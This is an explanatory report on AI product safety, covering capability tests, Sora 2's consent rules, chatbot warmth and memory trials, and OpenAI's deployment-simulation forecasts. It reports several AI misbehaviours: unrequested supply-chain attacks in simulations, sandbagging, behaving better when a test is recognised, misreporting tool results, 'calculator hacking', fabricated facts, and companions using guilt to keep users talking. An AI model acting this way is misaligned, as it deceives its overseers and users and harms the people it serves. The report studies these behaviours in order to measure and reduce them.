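Switching off the safeguards sets the pass-through rate in the risk formula to 100% for these requests. The institute measured what could happen after the safeguards fail, but not how often ordinary users would try to attack a network or how often ChatGPT would help them. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards since the version the institute tested. The company offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals.

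The product also determines how much of the model's capability a user can reach. The models in the test worked for many hours with tools for attacking a network. A chat app that can't run code, or that stops after a few minutes, would give an attacker much less help. But a capability rating for one part of a product can understate what the whole product can do. GPT-Live's low rating, for example, did not cover the stronger model it calls.

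The result makes a failed safeguard more serious. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never broke into Zero Energy, although the institute notes that it might have with more time or different prompting. Someone who got past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra would have a model that succeeded every time. Even if the pass-through rate stayed the same, the expected harm would have risen.

### Whether tests overstate or understate the danger

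One objection to capability tests is that answering questions about biology is much easier than doing biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides a contrast with the laboratory trial. In this study, 57 people with little biology experience worked through difficult questions and problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts without AI had also taken four of the tests, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

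Both studies used models from around mid-2025, but AI appeared to help much more with questions answered on a computer than with laboratory work. The figures are not directly comparable, since one study measured correct answers and the other measured completed tasks. Still, the contrast suggests that a high score on such questions can greatly overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. In one laboratory task, the models often gave incorrect answers, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than those without it.

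The opposite objection is that uplift studies underestimate the danger because the participants use AI badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same kinds of models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse. The group's only training in using AI was a four-hour session, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer.

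Hong and colleagues reply that both objections may be right. Tests of the model alone could exaggerate how much it helps untrained people, and trials with untrained people could miss what a more skilled user would achieve. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their study also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

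Trials are also slow compared with the pace of new releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 before this trial had finished, and the published results cover models that are now more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic has judged capable of significantly helping well-resourced attackers. A developer can't run an eight-week trial before every launch, but it can use occasional trials to check how well its faster tests predict what people achieve with a model.

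The objection about hands-on skill has less force in cybersecurity, because the model can carry out the attack itself rather than rely on a novice to follow instructions. The test differs from a real attack mainly because it has no defenders and uses an artificial network. The institute describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is fair for capability in that setting, but the result is not a lower limit on how often the models would succeed against a company with people watching its systems.

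### Capability and everyday harm

Capability also affects harms far below these thresholds. An image generator that garbles lettering is of little use for faking a receipt. Once it can draw clear text, more people will try to fake receipts with it, and each fake is more likely to pass as real.

Suppose a scammer makes 10,000 calls using an imitation of a relative's voice. If one person in 1,000 believes a robotic imitation and sends money, the scammer gets 10 victims. If a better model fools five in 1,000, the scammer gets 50. The AI company would see the same number of requests and the same pass-through rate, but the harm per output would be five times as high.

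A developer can test how realistic a model's output is by asking people to tell generated voices or pictures from real ones. If half the samples are real, guessing would score about 50%, so a drop in accuracy from 90% with an old model to 55% with a new one would be a warning sign. Such a test probably understates how convincing the fakes are in practice, because participants know that some samples are fake, while a parent who hears their child's frightened voice on the phone hasn't been told that it might be.

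These harms are common enough that the developer can check its predictions against traffic and victims' reports. They mostly fall outside the frameworks for severe risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This avoids applying a framework designed for disasters to an ordinary harm, but it also means no capability threshold obliges the company to act when its models become more persuasive.

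Greater capability can also make a product safer. A model that is better at medicine should make fewer dosing errors, and one that is better at interpreting conversations may detect sooner that a user is in danger.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when someone seriously tries to get it to. Propensity is how readily it behaves in a certain way under given conditions. One model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely deceive anyone unless asked, while another may lie badly but often.

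Capability and propensity need different tests, and the same rate can mean different things for each. If a model carries out a cyberattack in one of 20 attempts when testers tell it to, it has the capability, and an attacker could keep trying until it succeeds. A model that launches an unrequested attack in one of 20 ordinary tasks has a dangerous propensity, and would launch 50,000 attacks over a million such tasks even if no user were malicious.

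The AI Security Institute has also tested GPT-6 Astra for propensity, meaning what the model does without being told to, whereas in Zero Energy the testers had told it to break in. In September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on.

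Developers can sometimes argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious damage, but that argument weakens as capabilities grow. For AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, Anthropic expects developers to depend heavily on this argument at first, and later to need other support, such as evidence that the systems have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

A model's propensities can also make capability tests unreliable. If a model detects a test and deliberately performs poorly, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is below a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

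In consumer products, a model's propensities can cause harm even when it has no unusual abilities. A capability threshold would not have detected GPT-4o's tendency to encourage delusions, because agreeing with a user takes no special skill. Kirgis and colleagues found that propensity can also differ between a website and an API, so a developer needs to measure it in the product people use.

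## Examining the interface, the defaults and the audience

Developers have no standard test for product design, but they can review each feature and ask which factor of the risk formula it changes, ideally before launch. *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* includes a checklist in which Potapov asks AI companies whether they assess misuse of a new feature "before it ships, or after the first incident". Potapov works for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation.

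### Reviewing a product feature by feature

The table lists seven questions a reviewer can ask, with the factor that each answer is most likely to change.

| Question | Example of a risk | Factor most affected |
|---|---|---|
| What can users put in? | A photo or voice recording lets them target a particular person | Share of harmful requests |
| What does the product remember? | A user can build up a harmful request over several chats | Pass-through rate |
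| Which tools can it use? | The product can send a scam message as well as write it | Harm per output |
| What is on by default? | New pictures go to a public feed unless the user objects | Depends on the setting |
| Who sees the output? | A cruel video reaches a whole school | Harm per output |
| How many steps does abuse take? | One click replaces a long series of actions | Share of harmful requests |
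| What keeps people using it? | The chatbot pleads with users not to leave | Number of uses |

For each feature, the reviewer can then work through four steps:

1. Describe what the feature changes for an ordinary user, for someone who wants to cause harm and for someone in distress.
2. Name the factors it changes and say whether each will rise or fall.
3. Check how it combines with features the product already has.
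4. Choose a measurement that would show, after launch, whether the prediction was wrong.

The third step matters because two harmless features can be dangerous together. Potapov gives the example of adding voice cloning to a product that writes text, which lets a scammer script a call and make it in a relative's voice. A product with ten features has 45 pairs of features, but if the tenth is new, only the nine pairs that include it need review.

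Defaults matter because many people never change them. Suppose 10% of an image app's users change the setting that controls who sees their pictures. Then 90% of users will post publicly if the default is public, but only 10% will if it is private.

The number of steps can matter as much. To make a fake nude of a classmate, a user might have to find a photo, save it, open an editor, upload the photo, write a request, reword it after a refusal, download the result and send it to someone. If 30% of people gave up at each of these eight steps, about 6% would finish, compared with 49% if there were two steps. A button that edits any picture in a feed, like Grok's on X, removes several steps. Extra steps are less likely to stop a determined abuser than someone acting on impulse, so their effect depends on who the users are.

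Memory and retention features are harder to fit into the formula. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier mention of suicide may respond more safely to a vague message a week later, but the same memory could deepen an unhealthy attachment. Because this harm builds up slowly, the reviewer should count affected users rather than outputs.

### How OpenAI designed Sora 2

OpenAI's social video app Sora is a useful case because the company published the app's rules both at launch and shortly before closing it. People used Sora to make short videos with sound from written prompts and share them in a scrolling feed. It ran on a new model, Sora 2. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) and *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), both from 30 September, describe the original design.

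People needed an invitation to join, and the first users were in the US and Canada. This limited total use while OpenAI learned how people behaved, but it did not limit what any one user could do. OpenAI gave a different reason for the invitations in its launch post, saying it wanted people to join with their friends.

The app rejected all video uploads and any photo that showed a realistic person. This blocked the easiest way to make a fake video of a private individual, since a written description is unlikely to reproduce a stranger's face. But a model may have learned what celebrities look like, so OpenAI also refused written requests for public figures.

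A real person could appear in a video only by creating a "cameo", a feature OpenAI later renamed "characters". The user recorded a short video with sound, which the app used to verify their identity and capture their likeness. They chose who could use the cameo and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see and remove every video in which they appeared, including other people's unposted drafts. Being able to see these videos gave them a chance to report abuse, whereas the target of a fake made in an ordinary image generator may never know it exists.

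Sora's feed favoured people the user followed and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. OpenAI said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals that the ranking could use, including likes, remixes and the user's ChatGPT history, which the user could exclude in the settings. This design may reduce passive scrolling, but it encourages people to make more videos and so use the product more often. It could also spread a cruel video if many people wanted to make their own version.

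By default, teenagers could see only a limited number of videos a day in the Sora app's feed, and the rules on using their likeness were stricter. Parents could lift the viewing limit or turn off personalised ranking. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults, and adults could not start a conversation with a teenager. These settings mainly change who sees what, and they work only if OpenAI knows or correctly guesses a user's age.

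At launch, every video carried a visible watermark and hidden data recording where it came from. A watermark can reduce the harm a video does if viewers notice it and realise the scene is fake, but it does not stop anyone from making a harmful video. It helps less when a video humiliates someone even though everyone knows it is fake. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* acknowledges that a screenshot or a change of file format can remove the hidden data.

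The system card reports how well the filters caught unsafe videos. To test them, OpenAI took thousands of prompts from people trying to break the rules and generated videos with a version of the model that did not refuse. The table shows the card's scores converted to error rates.

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
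| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

These error rates cover only the check on finished videos. The app also blocked some prompts before making a video, so fewer of the same prompts should have gotten through overall. The results have no category for bullying, impersonation or fraud, which are among the main dangers of putting real people in videos. OpenAI says in the card that filters can't easily detect some deceptive content because it depends on context. To limit all three harms, the app relied heavily on its consent rules, and OpenAI published no measurements of how well those rules worked.

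### Consent for faces and for cartoon characters

OpenAI required people to opt in before Sora could use their faces, but it applied a much weaker rule to copyrighted characters, which were available until their owners opted out. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) pointed out at launch that the company gave people tight control over their own identity but left it to copyright owners to ask for removal.

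The difference between an opt-out and an opt-in rule matters most for those who do nothing. Suppose 1,000 companies own characters and 50 of them contact OpenAI in the first week. Users can make videos with the characters of the other 950 under an opt-out rule, but at most with the characters of the 50 under an opt-in rule. An opt-out rule for faces would have been far worse, because most people had never heard of Sora and would not have known to object.

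OpenAI had some reason to treat copyrighted characters differently from people's faces. A film studio has lawyers and its losses are mostly financial, while a private person shown in a fake sexual video may suffer harm that no payment can undo. Altman also wrote in *Sora update #1* that some copyright owners wanted fans to use their characters. But the opt-out rule made owners responsible for protecting their property from OpenAI's product. The Motion Picture Association objected that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. Three days after the launch, Altman announced that OpenAI would switch to a system similar to the one for faces.

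### What users did and how the rules changed

In Sora 2's first days, users made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and of Altman shoplifting, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. Sora blocked public figures who had not created a cameo, so Altman had presumably allowed others to use his likeness, though this doesn't mean he approved each video. OpenAI later offered a setting that restricted embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance, but users had to turn it on.

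About a week after launch, people were complaining that Sora refused all sorts of requests, including some for characters no longer under copyright. Tighter rules had reduced one problem but caused more wrongful blocking. The system card's low rates of wrongful blocking could not have predicted this, because OpenAI measured them before it changed the rules.

Altman also reported that users were each making many more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences. A small audience limits how far a harmful video spreads, but a fake that a bully sends to six classmates may hurt its target more than one that thousands of strangers scroll past.

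Several protections changed over the next few months. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* describes leaderboards of the most-remixed videos and most-used cameos. These gave users a reason to make videos that others would copy. The article also describes a period when people in four countries could join without an invitation. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, published on 23 March 2026, sets out the later rules.

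| Feature | At launch | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of real people | Not accepted | Accepted if the uploader states that the people shown have consented |
| Visible watermark | On all videos | On "many" videos, and always on shared ones made from photos of people |

The change to photos was the most important because it moved the decision about consent from the person shown to the person uploading. A cameo requires the person shown to sit in front of a camera, but anyone can tick a box to say that someone else consented to the use of their photo. OpenAI applied stricter filters to videos made from photos than to cameos, which may have offset some of the added risk. The uploader's statement could also help the company act against someone who lied, but only if it discovered the lie. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* noted that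 the company gave no external data on how well the measures worked.

The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, and downloads had fallen by 45% by January. The app closed on 26 April. Outside developers' access was due to end on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. The closure is therefore not evidence that the safety design failed, but without published data there is also little evidence that it succeeded.

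Closing a product doesn't remove the videos people have already copied elsewhere, and it ends the app's own tools for finding and deleting them. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* criticism from civil society groups that people harmed by the videos had no means of redress.

### A trial of text and voice

Sora's history can't show how much each feature mattered, because OpenAI changed several at once and published no comparison. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a product. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, did this with ChatGPT in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

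Researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

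The mode affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The engaging voice increased daily use by about 42% over text.

The engaging voice's effects on wellbeing are less clear. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. These differences are small, and the adjustment causes a problem because the voice itself changed how long people talked. Voice and text users who spent the same time with the chatbot are no longer randomly assigned groups.

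*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that the trial found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on people's wellbeing. The two accounts may differ because of the adjustment for time. Either way, the trial is weak evidence that a voice protects users, and it does not support the fear that an expressive voice makes the average user more dependent within a month.

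People who talked for longer were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less social at the end of the trial. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so loneliness may have led people to talk more rather than the reverse. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group that did not use a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain the fall.

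OpenAI created the two voices by giving the model different instructions, which changed what it said as well as how it said it. Automated graders flagged about 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of messages in text chats. One possible reason is that voice chats can cut people off before they finish a thought. To test whether tone alone matters, a developer would have to keep the words the same.

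### Trials of warmth and memory

A larger trial separated these features better. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional or political topics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

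People who used the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in having an AI companion in future, each by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Meanwhile, the appeal of the warm versions faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on emotional health, with an estimate of 0.00 standard deviations and a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.05. This narrow range makes a large average effect over one month unlikely, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people or harm that takes longer to appear.

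Some people came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, which the researchers treated as an early sign of dependence. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics. The pattern was measured by questionnaire and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, not the warmest one. That is a concern because the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. Developers who test only the weakest and strongest versions of a feature could also miss the riskiest setting, because the feature's effect may not increase steadily with its strength.

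Memory had little effect in this trial, although it made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found much the same in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered previous sessions, another drew on a survey about the user, and a third had no personal information. All three groups grew closer to the chatbot over the week, and neither kind of personalisation sped this up.

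There were hints of smaller effects. People whose chatbot had a memory revealed an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the group without personalisation, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After five days, both groups also felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. The group whose chatbot used the survey did not show the same decline in comfort with asking friends and experts.

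Potapov describes a companion with memory as "a categorically different risk surface" from a chatbot without one. The trials don't support such a strong claim for ordinary users over a few days or weeks. They provide little evidence about child exploitation, Potapov's main concern, or about people who confide in a companion for years.

The Google DeepMind trial also shows why it is useful to test a product before launch. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed that the chatbot was making some conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions. The main trial therefore tested a safer chatbot than the one they started with.

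### Messages that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps, which offer AI friends and partners, have a financial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies what these apps do when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, and two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt or pressure to stay.

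| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a company with a public-benefit mission, shows that a companion app can work without these messages. But the study doesn't establish whether developers wrote them into the other apps on purpose. The models may have learned them from human conversations or from training that rewarded longer chats.

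In data from Flourish, users said goodbye in about 12% of conversations. If users of the other five apps did so at the same rate, roughly 4% of their conversations would include a manipulative farewell (12% × 37%).

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the messages work. They asked 1,161 US adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and leave whenever they liked. People who received a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 more and stayed about 80 seconds longer. The other four manipulative messages had smaller effects, averaging 0.93 to 1.59 more messages.

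The evidence suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" message and out of anger after some of the others. Enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

A follow-up experiment suggests that companies might not learn of the problem from user complaints. People who read an exchange in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm were much more inclined to stop using the app (a score of 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell). The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" message, was also one of the least likely to put users off. It scored 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral farewell.

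The experiments measured extra time spent chatting rather than harm, and the paid participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot only once. An extra 80 seconds is trivial in one conversation. It might matter if it happened every night to a teenager trying to go to sleep, but the study included nobody in that position.

### Why such experiments are scarce

Usually only the company that makes a product can change it, and it has little reason to publish a result that makes a profitable feature look harmful. Outside researchers often have to use a substitute. De Freitas and colleagues built their own chat app, and Kirk and colleagues used an older model that anyone can download. The trials closest to a major company's real product had authors who worked there.

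To compare chatbot users fairly with people who don't use one, researchers need to give the second group something else to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted with Replika for three weeks while the other played word games.

The most serious harms are also too rare for trials of this size to detect. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a severe crisis in a given month, and a new feature doubles that rate. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial with 981 people would probably include no cases. Even if a company had enough users, it couldn't ethically expose them to a feature it expected to cause such crises.

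Researchers therefore measure milder and more common signs, such as attachment or loneliness, and assume that these are related to the rare disasters. That assumption is reasonable but untested. The company may also replace the model or, as with Sora, shut down the product before a long trial is finished.

### Engagement features or vulnerable users?

When someone comes to harm after months of talking to a chatbot, critics tend to blame features that encourage heavy use, while others point out that the person was already unwell. There is some evidence for each view.

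*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study in which adolescents' mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that some adolescents were using AI to cope. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants' dependence after the first week strongly predicted their dependence at the end, and those who had used companion apps before tended to become more dependent.

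*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) collected accounts from people who felt addicted to chatbots. Some blamed constant praise. One described a message, shown when users tried to delete their account, that appealed to "the love that we shared". These accounts help identify features worth testing, but people can be wrong about why they formed a habit.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. Only 37% answered the second survey, which the researchers corrected for statistically. They did not assign anyone to use the app, so unhappiness may have led to the use.

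Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned who got a warm chatbot, so that group's greater attachment was an effect of the warmth rather than of users' vulnerability. Assigning people emotional topics also raised their reliance on the chatbot, by about 9 points compared with 3 for warmth.

A product can be responsible for harm even if most of the users harmed were already vulnerable. Suppose an app has a million users, 5% of them vulnerable, and a new feature doubles everyone's risk of a crisis. The risk rises from 1% to 2% for vulnerable users and from 0.01% to 0.02% for the rest. The feature then causes 595 extra crises, 500 of them (84%) among vulnerable users.

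## Predicting the rate of harm before launch

Trials with volunteers take weeks and are too small to detect rare harms, so a developer preparing to launch a new model needs a faster way to estimate how often it will misbehave in real use. The usual safety tests don't provide that estimate. In 2026 OpenAI published a method that replays past conversations, using the new model to generate the replies. Other researchers have developed methods for failures too rare to appear in a replay.

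### Why scores on hard prompts are not rates

OpenAI's system cards report how each model does on "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. As with GPT-Live's test sets, the score is an average over cases OpenAI picked, not over all the messages people send.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on hard prompts with the rates of unsafe replies measured in ChatGPT's traffic. In that traffic, 53 of every 100,000 replies were unsafe because of sexual content and 5.5 because of self-harm, a nearly tenfold difference. The scores on hard prompts did not show this difference, as GPT-5.1 gave an unsafe reply to 6.6% of the prompts about sexual content and 7.2% of those about self-harm.

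The scores can also be a poor guide to how the real rate changes from one model to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe replies to hard prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, but the real rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. On extremism, no model gave an unsafe reply to the hard prompts, so the test couldn't show whether models had improved or worsened. The real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000, though the size of the rise is uncertain because the lower figure probably rests on one or two replies.

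OpenAI tried to convert the scores into rates. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating scores to real rates and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. They fitted each line to data from only three earlier models, which is very few. The prediction was close for violent content (12.1 predicted, 13.7 actual) but far too low for non-violent crime (0.7 predicted, 11.4 actual).

Another problem is that models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Models should recognise a test less often when its hard prompts come from real users than when they are invented.

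### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published on 16 June, introduced the alternative, which the company calls deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample past conversations. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
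2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers the message in an environment as close to the real product as OpenAI can make it.
3. Audit the replies. An automated system searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not yet defined.
4. Freeze the graders and predict. OpenAI fixes the instructions for the grader in each category, including any new ones from the audit, and counts the share of replies that fall into each. That share is the prediction.
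5. Check after launch. OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compares the results with the predictions.

OpenAI has to freeze the graders because a change in labelling can look like a change in behaviour, as happened with Instagram's nudity figures.

The researchers write the predicted rate as r_c(X → Y). Here X is the new model, Y is the older model whose conversations they replay, and c is the category of misbehaviour. The realised rate, which they measure once people are using X, is r_c(X). For example, they predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce hateful content in 25.1 of every 100,000 replies, based on conversations people had had with GPT-5.2. The realised rate was 39.0:

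r_hate(5.4 → 5.2) = 25.1 per 100,000

r_hate(5.4) = 39.0 per 100,000

The prediction was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Williams and colleagues express errors as factors because an error of 14 per 100,000 would be trivial for a common problem but very large for a rare one.

The predicted rate combines two terms from the risk formula, the share of harmful requests and the pass-through rate. It leaves out the number of uses and the harm done by each output, so two products with the same predicted rate could do very different amounts of harm.

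The method also simulates only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. That may not hold for harms that build up slowly, because the new model has no influence on the conversation before its reply.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

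The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to people who upload photos, for example.

The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or unsafe content, such as harassment, help with self-harm and encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made their predictions for GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 after the fact, but they publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release.

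They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real results. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, so OpenAI could not have used these forecasts to decide whether to launch it. After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made their method look better than it was.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

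A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Across three launches and the nine categories with hard-prompt scores, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the scores were always zero and so predicted no change.

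When the real change was smaller, simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the hard prompts in nine, little better than chance. Mistakes about small changes matter less, and some of those changes may be noise.

The predicted rates were often close to the real ones. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, and any method that puts them in roughly the right order would produce a high correlation.

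A stricter test compares deployment simulation with the simplest forecast, that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. Deployment simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
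| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in lying about tools, which means misreporting or inventing the results of a web search or other tool. A forecast that assumed no change would have missed this rise.

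The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the prediction, while the old rate would have been off by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The error in predicting emotional reliance may matter more for users' safety. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall slightly, but it rose to about two and a half times its previous level. A developer relying on this forecast would have had no reason to add protections before launch.

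Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed substantially. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This advantage matters because large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. However, the developer doesn't know before launch which rates will change, and a predicted rise could be an error in the simulation. One reasonable policy is to investigate large predicted changes, but not to treat a prediction of no change as reassurance.

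The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than hard prompts do is also modest. Simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories the researchers could compare, and its average advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They say this should not count as a confirmed prediction, because they made their corrections after seeing the results. The difference was not significant with the forecasts they registered before the launch (p = 0.13).

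The audit has had less testing. The researchers later ran it on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and it found the behaviour. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. This one success is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rarer or better hidden.

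### Changed conversations or an unrealistic simulation?

The two main reasons a forecast can be wrong are that people talked to the new model differently from the old one, or that the simulation didn't match the real product. To tell these causes apart, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the launch, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. They write the resulting rate as r_c(5.4 → 5.4).

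This second simulation uses the right conversations, so any remaining gap between it and real traffic comes mainly from the test environment. The difference between the two simulations comes from the change in conversations, because the model and the environment are the same in both. The two factors multiply to give the whole error:

r_c(5.4) ÷ r_c(5.4 → 5.2) = [r_c(5.4) ÷ r_c(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r_c(5.4 → 5.2)]

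Suppose the original forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 12 and the real rate is 30. The environment accounts for a factor of 2.5 (30 ÷ 12) and the changed conversations for a factor of 1.2 (12 ÷ 10), which multiply to give the threefold error. The two errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

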